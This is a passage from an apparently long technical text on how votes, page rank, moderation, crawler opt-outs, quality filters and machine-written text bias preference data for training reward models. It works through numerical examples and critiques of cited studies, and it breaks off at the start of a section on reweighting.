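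Votes also influence who keeps writing. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) upvoted new questions at random on the programming site Stack Overflow and followed 22,856 askers. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those with an extra vote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the rest, and 18.4% had answered someone else's, compared with 16.3%. A second upvote had no additional effect. One vote has a small effect, but over years such effects help determine whose writing ends up in the archive.

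### Communities and posting times

Raw scores depend heavily on traffic, so an average answer in a busy community can outscore an excellent one in a quiet community. Pairing answers to the same question removes most of that difference, but communities also differ in what earns a vote. In experiments reported with the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), a model trained on one Reddit community predicted votes poorly in an unrelated one, for instance when it was trained on cooking and tested on cars. An answer's position on the page also affects votes more in some communities than in others. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) estimates that this effect is twice as large on Superuser, a Stack Exchange site about computers, as on the mathematics site.

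Answers to the same question still differ in age. An early comment has more time to collect votes, and it arrives while the question is fresh. To account for this, SHP includes only pairs in which the higher-scoring comment is no older than the other. It contains 385,563 such pairs from 18 communities. The Stanford team reasoned that if the later comment won despite having had less exposure, readers must have liked it better. They left out pairs in which the earlier comment won because exposure could explain the result.

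The argument is sensible for a single pair if the later comment had fewer readers. But the rule also makes the later comment the winner in every pair, so any feature more common in later comments will look like something readers prefer. Suppose readers of a forum are indifferent between technical and plain comments, and the earlier comment in a pair wins 60% of the time because more people see it. Technical comments take longer to write, so the plain comment was posted first in 80 of 100 mixed pairs.

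| Which comment came first | Pairs | Technical wins | Plain wins | Pairs kept by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 32 | 48 | 32 technical wins |
| Technical | 20 | 12 | 8 | 8 plain wins |
| All | 100 | 44 | 56 | 40 |

Without the rule, plain comments win 56 of 100 pairs, a Bradley-Terry difference of 0.24 in their favour. With the rule, technical comments win 32 of the 40 remaining pairs, a difference of 1.39 in the other direction. The rule reverses the exposure bias and makes it almost six times as large. Developers might not notice, because they often hope readers prefer slow, careful comments.

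Someone with all 100 pairs could compute technical comments' win rate separately for each order, then average the two rates, 40% and 60%, to get the true rate of 50%. This calculation needs the pairs that the rule discards. The time stamps in SHP show how far apart two comments were posted, but not how often technical comments lost when they came first.

The assumption about exposure can also fail. A comment posted at midnight may have fewer readers in its first hours than one posted the next morning, and on a page sorted by votes, a later comment that rises quickly can overtake an earlier one in views. The rule also doesn't control for author names or visible scores. The Stanford team states that readers see the running score and that it influences them, so the labels may differ from those that independent votes would have produced. The team suggests training on pairs in which one comment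 scored at least twice as high as the other. This removes many near-ties, but a comment whose lucky early votes attracted many more still passes the filter easily.

### The "Happy Monday!" experiment

Loghmani tested whether a chatbot would learn a bias from the day of posting. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question site about university life, Monday's answers score higher on average than Friday's. Questions follow the same weekly pattern, and their scores rise and fall with their view counts, which suggests that the pattern comes more from traffic than from any weekly change in writing quality.

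Loghmani kept questions with several answers, and texts of fewer than 180 words, leaving 33,194 answers to 14,319 questions. Of these answers, 4,937 were written on a Monday, and Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of each as a visible marker of the day. Loghmani then used supervised fine-tuning to train a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to imitate answers to 5,000 of the questions. Another 3,000 questions were for testing. The rest supplied 11,886 pairs of answers, at most ten per question, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred.

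For the second stage, Loghmani used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. The table shows the share of test answers containing each word.

| Model | "Happy" | "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After supervised tuning | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After preference tuning | 21.2% | 11.8% |

After supervised tuning, "Happy" appeared in close to one in seven answers, about the same share as in the data. Preference tuning then raised that share by more than half. Loghmani concludes that the model learned the weekday effect and amplified it.

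The training pairs support that conclusion less strongly. In pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 51.9%. If Monday made no difference, we would expect 922.5 wins with a standard error of $\sqrt{1845}/2 = 21.5$, so the observed count is about 1.65 standard errors above that. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The evidence is weaker still because the same answer can appear in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

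A split this slight could still produce the increase in "Happy". DPO limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and Loghmani set the strength of that limit, $\beta$, to 0.1. At the optimum, a difference of $r$ in reward multiplies the odds of producing a text by $e^{r/\beta}$. The split gives the greeting a reward advantage of $\ln(958/887) = 0.077$, which multiplies its odds by $e^{0.77}$, or about 2.2. This would raise "Happy" from 13.7% to 25.5%, somewhat above the 21.2% observed. If the same split had gone against Monday, "Happy" would have fallen to about 7%.

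DPO amplifies a chance imbalance as strongly as a real one, so the jump from 13.7% to 21.2% is not evidence that weekday traffic caused the imbalance. Neither is the jump's small p-value ($6.5 \times 10^{-10}$), which comes from 25 runs with different random seeds, all trained on the same pairs. It measures how reliably those pairs lead to more "Happy", not how the result would vary with a different sample of answers.

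The experiment also had no control marker. Loghmani could have added a different greeting to a randomly chosen seventh of the answers, so that only chance connected it to scores, and repeated the training with several such random choices. If "Happy" rose no more than these greetings typically did, the weekday would not be needed to explain the increase. The figures for "Monday" are another reason to want this control. "Monday" became 30% more common during preference tuning while "Happy" became 55% more common, although the added greeting always contained both words. Some of the increase in "Happy" probably came from other phrases containing it.

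The near-even split isn't surprising, since both answers in a pair belong to the same question and share much of its traffic, whereas the weekly pattern in average scores comes mostly from comparing different questions. Loghmani's experiment still shows how a 52 to 48 preference in the data can become a conspicuous habit in a chatbot. It is unclear whether the weekday bias remains when answers to the same question are paired, and Loghmani's other tests, on news headlines and simulated data, concern different confounders.

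### Rank on the page

*Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) reports a year of Reddit activity by 309 consenting users. They were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. That ratio reflects both position and appeal, because Reddit puts well-liked posts near the top. A sharp drop in interactions between ranks 25 and 26, where the page ended by default, is better evidence of the effect of position alone, because the two posts should be about equally appealing but readers had to load another page to reach the lower one.

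Comments face a similar cut-off. By default, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post, and popular posts can attract thousands. A low score for a comment below the cut-off is weak evidence of how readers would have received it.

We can add exposure to the invented forum by varying how many readers see each answer. In casual threads, 30% of readers upvote a technical answer and 40% upvote a plain one. If a technical answer at the top of the page has 400 readers and a plain one further down has 100, the technical answer gets 120 upvotes and the plain one gets 40. On the logarithmic scale that Askell and colleagues used, they score 7 and 5. The less popular style gets more upvotes whenever it has over a third more readers, because 40% is a third more than 30%.

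To adjust for an answer's rank, an analyst would need to know its rank when each reader arrived, which an ordinary archive does not keep. Adjusting for the final rank instead would introduce selection bias, because votes help determine that rank.

### Earlier votes

Early upvotes may predict later ones because good texts attract both, so the correlation cannot show that one causes the other. To test for causation, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on a social news site. They randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or no added vote as soon as they appeared.

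The first person to view an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untreated comment. The advantage accumulated, and upvoted comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. Downvotes had no such lasting effect, because some readers added downvotes while others upvoted to correct them, and the two responses eventually cancelled out.

The extra vote may have changed readers' opinions, or it may have attracted readers who were more inclined to upvote. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team could separate these explanations because it observed the same users repeatedly. The manipulation drew more votes overall. The team found little sign that it attracted a different type of voter, but the share of upvotes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from changed opinions. In the notation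 above, the response $Y_i(x, a, v_i)$ depends on $v_i$, which means that a reader's response to the same text can change with the displayed score.

Herding also varied by subject. MIT News reports that it appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology, general news or the "fun" category. A reward model trained across subjects would therefore learn from votes that are closer to independent judgments in some subjects than in others.

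The site did not sort comments by popularity, so the 25% does not include any gain from a better position. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit, where votes do affect rank. After four days, excluding the experimental vote, posts given a random upvote scored on average 11% higher than untreated posts, and posts given a random downvote scored 5% lower. The upvote also made a post 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 25% that Muchnik and colleagues found, because a single vote is a larger share of the score on a site where comments receive few votes.

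The results for comments look different. An upvote did not significantly raise the average score, but a downvote lowered it by 37%. The uneven group sizes are a reason for caution. The program assigned each comment to one of three groups with equal probability, yet the analysis includes 35,704 upvoted comments, 31,830 downvoted ones and 28,952 controls. Random assignment of that many comments would almost never leave a group more than a few hundred away from an equal share of 32,162. Comments probably dropped out of the analysis at different rates in each group, so those that remain may not be comparable. The results for posts are more trustworthy because the three groups of posts are nearly equal in size.

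Herding confounds scores when some kinds of text attract early votes for reasons other than their quality. If early votes arrived at random, herding would add noise without favouring any kind of text. Suppose friends of the author quickly upvote 60% of technical comments but only 20% of plain ones, and each such vote raises the final score by 25%. If readers otherwise like the two styles equally, technical comments will score $1.15/1.05$ times as high on average, an advantage of almost 10%. Herding also makes a hundred votes less informative than a hundred separate judgments, since later voters partly repeat earlier ones.

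### Voters and their aims

Only some readers vote. About half of the Reddit users whom Glenski and colleagues followed voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. In 73% of the votes on posts, the voter had viewed neither the content nor the comments, and so was judging the headline. A reward model trained on the full articles would be fitted to predict votes from text that most of the voters never read.

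The sample is a small group of volunteers who installed a browser extension, and readers can judge some posts from the headline alone. The figure also doesn't apply to comments, because their text is on the page when a reader votes. Datasets that compare comments, such as SHP, therefore avoid most of this problem.

Voters also differ in what they are trying to judge, and their aims can correlate with what they choose to read. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and like jargon more than other people do. To measure the harm this correlation does, they used HH-RLHF, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one half, people asked for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the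 less harmful answer counts as the preferred one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the standard behind each label, helpfulness or harmlessness, as the rater's aim, so the aim always matches the type of prompt.

An earlier team had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as which answer to a provocative prompt is more helpful. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could then control the overlap with a parameter $\rho$, the probability that a prompt's type matches the rater's aim. At $\rho = 1$ the data have the original pattern, and at $\rho = 0.5$ the prompt's type is unrelated to the aim. The invented forum is at 0.8 by the same measure, since 800 of its 1,000 answers are in the style most common in their thread.

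They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 comparisons at each of six values of $\rho$. The base model feeds the text and the rater's aim into one network. The multihead model converts the text into an internal summary without using the aim, then passes the summary to one of two scoring layers, one for each aim. The adversarial model has the same two layers plus a second network that predicts the aim from the summary. It is trained to produce summaries that make this prediction fail, which should remove traces of the prompt's type that have no bearing on quality. The table shows how often each model predicted the label correctly on new cases where prompt type and aim did not match.

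| $\rho$ in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

At $\rho = 1$, all three models score below 55% (guessing would score 50%), and the adversarial model scores lowest. Positivity fails here because no training example shows what someone seeking help would choose after a provocative prompt, and changing the network design cannot make up for the missing data. Once a tenth of the training cases are mismatched, the adversarial model gains 5.4 percentage points and the base model only 1.0. At $\rho = 0.8$, the adversarial model is 4.6 points ahead of the base model and 2.7 ahead of the multihead model. At $\rho = 0.6$ or below, its lead over the multihead model is less than a point,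 so most of the remaining benefit comes from the separate scoring layers.

As $\rho$ increases from 0.5 to 1, the adversarial model's accuracy rises from 66.3% to 68.4% on matched cases but falls by ten points on mismatched cases. A developer who tests on held-out data from a confounded dataset would therefore see the best results where the confounding is most severe.

The mismatched labels are synthetic, so accuracy on them partly measures agreement with whatever produced them. They also seem slightly harder to predict, since all three models do better on matched cases even at $\rho = 0.5$, where training contains equal numbers of both kinds. Comparing results across values of $\rho$ is more informative than looking at the exact percentages.

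A bigger obstacle to using this method on forum data is that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave all three models the rater's aim, in both training and testing. The adversarial model needs the aim to choose a scoring layer and to train the network that guesses it. The researchers acknowledge that real systems rarely observe a rater's aim, and they suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their aims from their history. Neither is possible with an old archive of anonymous votes, because nobody can question the voters or tell which votes came from the same person.

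## Moderation, filtering and survival: selection in what remains

An archive of old votes is missing many of the texts as well as the voters' aims. An automatic filter may block a post before anyone reads it, and moderators or the author may delete it later. An archiving program may miss it, or the site's owner may block the program. Whoever builds the training set may then discard the text as toxic or badly written. The probability that a text gets past all of these steps, called its observation propensity, is the product of the survival rates at each step, so small differences compound. If technical answers survive each of five steps 90% as often as plain ones, they survive all five only 59% as often.

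### Rude answers in the invented forum

Suppose members of the invented forum write 1,000 new answers, 250 for each combination of rude or polite and useful or useless, so rudeness and usefulness are unrelated. The moderators tolerate rude answers that are useful, but they delete 80% of those that are rude and useless.

| Answers | Written | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Rude and useful | 250 | 250 |
| Rude and useless | 250 | 50 |
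| Polite and useful | 250 | 250 |
| Polite and useless | 250 | 250 |

Among the answers that remain, 83% of the rude ones are useful, against 50% of the polite ones. If readers upvote exactly the useful answers, a reward model that uses only tone will score rude answers $\ln 5 = 1.61$ points higher.

A model that could judge usefulness perfectly would avoid this error, because an answer gets upvotes exactly when it is useful, whatever its tone. But tone is usually easier to detect than usefulness. A model that can't tell whether an answer is correct will predict these votes better if it adds points for rudeness.

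An analyst who knows the survival rates can correct the bias by weighting each surviving answer by one over its survival rate. Each of the 50 surviving rude, useless answers then counts five times, which restores the original 250. An analyst who wrongly believed that half of these answers had survived would count each one twice and still conclude that 71% of rude answers are useful.

If the moderators delete all 250 rude, useless answers, every rude answer left in the archive is useful, and there are no useless ones to weight. The archive would look the same whether members had written a thousand rude, useless answers or none. Positivity fails, and nothing in the data can correct for the deletions.

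A short formula shows which patterns of deletion cause the bias. Let $x$ be 1 for rude answers and 0 for polite ones, let $y$ be 1 for useful answers and 0 for useless ones, and let $s_{xy}$ be the survival rate of each combination. Deletion multiplies the odds that an answer of tone $x$ is useful by $s_{x1}/s_{x0}$. The log-odds difference between rude and polite answers therefore shifts by

$$\ln\frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}.$$

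In the example this is $\ln\frac{1 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1} = 1.61$, which accounts for the whole of the false reward.

The shift is zero if each survival rate is the product of one factor that depends only on tone and another that depends only on usefulness. Suppose the moderators delete 20% of rude answers regardless of usefulness and, under a separate rule, half of useless answers regardless of tone. They keep 200 useful and 100 useless rude answers, and 250 useful and 125 useless polite ones. Two thirds of the remaining answers in each tone group are useful, so rudeness does not predict usefulness among them.

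Moderators of the Reddit debating community r/changemyview remove rude comments and, under a separate rule, comments that fail to challenge the original post, according to *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019). If they applied the two rules independently, the remaining comments would show no false link between tone and substance. But they would show one if moderators overlooked insults in otherwise excellent arguments.

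### Moderators, bots and authors

Deletion is modest across Reddit as a whole. Reddit reports that users created 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, while moderators, staff and authors removed 154 million, about 7% as many. Moderators made more than 81 million of these removals, 68.6% of them through automated systems. In 2020, moderators and staff removed 6% of content, according to Axios' *Reddit removed 6% of content on its platform in 2020* (2021).

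Some communities lose far more. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, checked whether sampled posts written in March of several years had been deleted or removed. A post can count as both.

| Community | Author deleted, 2018 | Author deleted, 2022 | Moderators removed, 2018 | Moderators removed, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/Advice | 51.6% | 47.4% | 9.7% | 42.8% |
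| r/AmItheAsshole | 45.8% | 43.1% | 13.9% | 78.4% |
| r/relationship_advice | 55.9% | 53.7% | 9.5% | 48.0% |

In a group of technology forums, authors had deleted 20% of the 2022 posts. Reagle also interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts. Some wanted to hide the post from people who might look at their profile, and some had solved their problem. Others had received unhelpful or aggressive replies, so a post's reception affects whether it survives.

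Moderators miss most of what they forbid, so a comment's survival is weak evidence that the community approves of it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that moderators removed one in twenty comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020. The 2020 estimate for pornographic comments was nearly half. The bias this creates depends on how survival rates differ between kinds of text. A reward learned only from surviving text adds the logarithm of the survival rate to the writers' reward, so removing one in ten comments of a given kind lowers the learned reward for that kind by only 0.11 points, while removing half lowers it by 0.69.

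Many removals have little to do with the text. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) counts 10.2 million removal explanations posted by Reddit bots, of which 5.6 million (55%) cite problems with the account. Only 15% of the explanations that moderators post under their own names do so. Communities often bar accounts that are new or have low scores, so the archive loses newcomers' writing regardless of its quality.

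Bots also make mistakes that people later reverse. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 communities that publish their logs. Bots took 44% of the actions, and 13.5% of all actions belonged to cases in which moderators disagreed. In 87% of these disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person last, and nearly always the person approved a comment straight after the bot removed it. The 87% figure covers only disputed cases, so it doesn't show what share of all bot removals was mistaken. A restored comment may also have missed part of its audience while it was hidden, and anyone learning preferences from the final score alone would attribute the lost votes to the text.

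Justin Huang and colleagues studied more than a hundred Reddit communities and found that moderators were also more likely to remove comments opposed to their own politics, as Godfrey (2024) reports in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), ten Arabic-speaking annotators judged posts that Facebook had removed during the Palestine-Israel conflict. For almost 30% of the posts, all ten saw no violation of Facebook's standards.

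Two findings about criticism of moderators are compatible because one is a removal rate among comments that mention moderators and the other describes the make-up of everything removed. In 16% of the communities in *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), moderators had removed more than 90% of the sampled comments containing the word "mod". *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that the average community removed 102 posts or comments that did not mention moderators for every one that did. It called removals that mention moderators extremely rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 comments mention moderators, and moderators remove 5,000 comments in total. At 102 to 1, about 49 of the removed comments mention moderators, so moderators removed nearly half of the comments that mention them and only 5% of the rest. The removal rate is the relevant figure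 for selection bias, although a rate from a study's own sample may not hold for the whole site.

Removal rates also change over time, and so does the way sites record them. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) finds fewer than 0.03 removed comments per Reddit community in the years before 2015, 197 in 2015 and as many as 845 later, with no matching jump in total comments. It attributes the increase to AutoModerator, a bot that applies rules written by moderators. I suspect part of the jump comes from changes in record-keeping, because a rate so close to zero is hard to believe on a site with active moderators. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) notes that Reddit's data feed now marks removed comments, but that it is unclear what happened to them in the early years.

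### Archives and opt-outs

Most researchers got their Reddit data from Pushshift, a service that continuously copied the site. *The anatomy of Reddit* reports that gaps in the data from 2006 to 2016 amounted to only 0.043% of comments and 0.65% of posts. About a quarter of the data had no author name because the account no longer existed, so researchers can't adjust for the author there. Pushshift may also lack anything that Reddit flagged as spam, or that moderators or authors removed before the copy was made, according to *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), and these losses don't show up as gaps.

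Even a small gap in the data can coincide with an important event. Pushshift stopped collecting comments from 25 to 27 January 2021, in the middle of the surge in GameStop shares that Reddit users helped drive. *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021) had to recover 322,773 comments from Reddit itself.

On the wider web, site owners can ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 55.4% of those with high factual standards blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7% of those with low standards. If crawlers obey and the outlets publish at equal rates, 44.6% of the reliable outlets' text remains in the corpus, compared with 96.3% of the unreliable outlets' text. A reward learned from the remaining text would favour the unreliable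 outlets' style by 0.77 points.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also looked at FineWeb, a widely used training corpus made from the public web archive Common Crawl. Outlets with high factual standards supplied 0.46% of its text in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking could explain the fall, but so could changes in what Common Crawl visited or in how much the outlets published. The share of FineWeb text that an automatic grader rated as educational rose slightly over the same years, so the corpus did not get worse in every respect.

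An opt-out may not reflect the writer's wishes. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries and found that between 0.70% and 3.82% opted out of AI training. In the Czech Republic, default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the opt-outs. A Czech shopkeeper's text can therefore be left out of the corpus because of a default setting in the shop's website software.

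Measurements based on the archive also undercount opt-outs. Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. A separate random sample from the Slovak domain registry showed that the Common Crawl list missed about a third of the country's opt-outs.

### The dataset builder's own filters

Developers discard much of the text they collect, often using a quality classifier that compares each document with a reference collection they consider good. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 used Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from popular Reddit posts as its reference. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools.

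The filter gave modestly higher scores to articles from larger schools and from schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas. A one-percentage-point rise in the average score was associated with a doubling of local home values, or with a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. All the school and area characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. The filter was also a poor measure of quality in other senses, since it gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. Among opinion pieces, a doubling in length raised the score by 9 points, and writing in the first or second person lowered it by 5.

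The effect of length on a classifier's scores depends on the reference collection. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), a classifier trained on a different reference, a set of instructions and answers called OpenOrca, gave shorter texts higher scores. A reward model trained on the filtered text could learn a preference for long or short answers that came from the filter rather than from writers or readers.

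Recent audits have found that filters remove some dialects much more often than others. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 filters and found that most were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. They also compared two versions of C4, a large web corpus, one made with a list of banned words and one without. The list cut the number of documents in African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604 (37%), while the corpus as a whole shrank by about 8%. However, an automatic classifier identified the dialect, and native speakers who checked a sample found that more than half of the documents had no features of it. Many of these were lists of search terms or names of rap artists. The 37% is therefore accurate for the documents the classifier selected but a poor estimate for everyday speech.

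Filters with the same purpose remove different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web text that mentioned named people. One list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men, partly because many of its matches were sexual terms. A quality classifier instead removed more of the mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). It kept 55% of sentences overall but 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful, so it increased the share of harmful text.

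Forum votes influence some of these filters. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained a quality classifier partly on top-scoring answers from r/explainlikeimfive, a Reddit community for simple explanations. Anything that raised those answers' scores, including good timing and lucky early votes, can then affect which pages the classifier keeps from across the web.

Developers also stack filters and vary their strength. The open model *Apertus* (2025) was trained on corpora that others had already filtered for quality and that its developers then filtered for consent, personal data and toxicity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting documents into quality tiers and repeating the better documents during training. Keeping the top three tiers worked best for the smallest training runs tested, and keeping the top six worked best for the largest. Two reward models built on such corpora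 could disagree about style merely because their developers had different amounts of computing power.

### Machine-written text

Some of the text that survives has no human author. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of web pages in Common Crawl contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranged from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked.

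The researchers ran detection programs on 5.1 million pages and corrected for both missed and false detections. Some error probably remains, because the corrected estimates for 2019, when almost no such text existed, ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% depending on how widely linked the sites were. This error is too small to cast doubt on the overall rise. The estimate covers web pages in general, so a particular forum could have much more or much less.

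Machine-written text is a direct problem for learning rewards from text alone, because that method depends on people writing what they favour. Suppose people use some turn of phrase in 10% of their texts and a language model uses it in 40%. If the model writes 24% of the corpus, the phrase appears in 17.2% of all texts, and its log-odds rise from −2.20 to −1.57. The learned reward for the phrase rises too, although human taste has not changed. Machine-written text may also reinforce an earlier mistake. A chatbot trained on the invented forum's reversed reward would write technical answers, and in a later scrape those answers would count as evidence that people like technical style.

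Votes give some protection if people cast them, because they record how readers received the text, whoever wrote it. Restricting the corpus to text from before 2022 also helps, but the tastes it reflects will be older. Removing every page that a detector flags is riskier, because some people write in the patterns typical of language models and the filter would delete their work for its style.

### When deletion depends on the vote

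One form of selection leaves Bradley-Terry scores intact. Epidemiologists rely on it in case-control studies, where they recruit most of the patients with a rare disease but only a small sample of healthy people. The share of sick people in such a study doesn't show how common the disease is in the population. But the odds ratio, which compares the odds of disease between exposed and unexposed people, is still correct as long as recruitment depended only on who was sick.

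For a forum, let $s_1$ be the survival rate of answers with an upvote and $s_0$ that of answers without one, and suppose that nothing else affects survival. If a share $q(x)$ of the answers of kind $x$ received an upvote, the log-odds of an upvote among the survivors are

$$\ln\frac{q(x)\,s_1}{(1-q(x))\,s_0} = \ln\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)} + \ln\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

The last term is the same for every kind of answer, so it cancels when we compare two of them.

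For example, suppose 50 of 100 technical answers and 60 of 100 plain ones have an upvote, and moderators delete half of the answers without upvotes in each group. That leaves 50 technical answers with an upvote and 25 without, and 60 plain answers with an upvote and 20 without. The upvote rates rise to 67% and 75%, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.3. But the odds of an upvote double in both groups, from 1 to 2 for technical answers and from 1.5 to 3 for plain ones. Their ratio is still 1.5, so plain answers still lead by $\ln 1.5 = 0.41$ in log-odds.

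The exception applies to differences in log-odds, not in percentages. If the moderators delete half of the answers without upvotes in the forum's original expert and casual threads, technical style still lowers the log-odds of an upvote by 0.54 in expert threads and 0.44 in casual ones. But the gap in upvote rates, originally 10 points in both, shrinks to 6.5 points in expert threads and grows to 11 in casual ones. An analyst working in percentages might wrongly conclude that casual readers mind jargon more. The confounding by thread type also remains, because this kind of deletion preserves existing log-odds differences.

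Now suppose the moderators consider both text and votes, and delete half of the technical answers without upvotes but no plain answers. This leaves 50 technical answers with upvotes and 25 without, an upvote rate of 67%, while the rate for plain answers stays at 60%. Technical style appears to lead by $\ln 2 - \ln 1.5 = 0.29$, which has the wrong sign. The formula from the rude-answers example, with upvotes in place of usefulness, gives the shift as $\ln 2 = 0.69$.

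Some deletion depends only on votes. Reagle describes a bot on r/relationship_advice that removes the text of any post that gets too many upvotes, to protect the author from unwanted attention. No text above the limit survives, so the remaining posts can show which texts tend to do well or badly below it, but not which would exceed it.

Selection that involves both score and text seems more common. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined which Reddit comments an AI search tool uses in its answers. Of the selected comments, 0.53% had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1% of all comments fetched. The tool also favoured long comments and those with links. A corpus built from its selections would keep the log-odds differences only if the tool favoured long comments equally strongly at every score.

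### What can be recovered

Statisticians classify missing data by what the losses depend on. Data are missing completely at random when the losses are unrelated to anything of interest, for example if a disk failure destroys a random tenth of the answers. Such losses make estimates less precise but do not bias them.

Data are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance of losing an item depends only on facts we still have for every item, including the lost ones. Suppose moderators of the invented forum delete half of the casual answers and a tenth of the expert ones, without regard to style or votes. That leaves 250 casual and 450 expert answers, and weighting the two thread types by those counts gives upvote rates of 56% for technical style and 66% for plain. An analyst needs only a count of deletions by thread type to restore the equal weights and recover the true rates of 50%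 and 60%.

Data are missing not at random when the losses still depend on the missing information after we account for everything recorded. In the rude-answers example, the deleted answers are missing not at random if no record of them remains, but they would be missing at random if a log kept their tone and usefulness. The classification therefore depends on the records as well as on the moderators, and we cannot tell from the surviving data alone which case applies.

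Repeated snapshots can supply the missing records. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) saved comments as people posted them, then requested each one from Reddit again 24 hours later. Between May 2016 and March 2017, this method recovered the text of 4.6 million comments that moderators had removed. With both the removed and the surviving text, an analyst can estimate how survival depends on tone, topic or dialect.

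A single check after 24 hours misses later losses. Reagle followed posts for 100 days and found that most removals happened within the first week, but a few happened after more than a month. Snapshots also miss anything that a filter blocks before it appears. A second, independent record helps distinguish text that was never collected from text that was later deleted. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) compares an archive of code with a separate log of changes that programmers had published. If the log lists a change that the archive lacks, the researchers can investigate whether the archive missed it or the programmer erased it.

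Moderation logs can show who removed a comment and why, but they have gaps. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments that Alipour and colleagues studied came with a usable reason, and the communities that publish logs are mostly political or controversial. *Venire* (2024) points out that moderators choose which cases to decide. Nobody may have examined a comment that has no log entry, so we can't count it as approved.

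Logs and snapshots don't show the votes that a removed comment would have received. The analyst has to either assume that readers would have treated it like surviving comments with the same recorded characteristics, or pay people to judge the recovered text. Collecting new snapshots has also become harder, because Reddit's rules forbid unauthorised scraping and don't let apps keep text that its author has deleted. Survival rates from older snapshots can be badly out of date. Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole removed 14% of the sampled posts from 2018 and 78% of those from 2022, so weights based on the earlier rate would be far too small for the later posts.

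## Estimating propensities and reweighting the corpus

Survival weights correct for texts that disappeared, but not for how the remaining texts reached their particular readers. That correction requires weights based on a different probability.

The assignment propensity is the probability that a given kind of text was written for or shown to a given reader. In the invented forum, technical answers have an assignment propensity of 0.8 in expert threads and 0.2 in casual ones. The observation propensity, introduced above for deleted texts, also includes the probability that a reader's response was recorded. It is 1 for every answer in the forum's original table, because nobody deleted anything and the table records every reader's vote or silence.

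Papers often call both the assignment propensity and the observation propensity "the propensity score". Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider which texts reach which raters, so theirs is an assignment propensity. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) define the propensity as the probability that a user gives feedback on a response, which is an observation propensity. In the forum example, every vote's observation propensity is 1, so dividing by it would leave the false 14-point lead for technical style unchanged. Where both processes operate, the weight is one over the product of the two probabilities. If half of the technical answers in casual threads survived, each survivor would count $1/(0.2 \times 0.5) = 10$ times.

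### Weighting the invented forum

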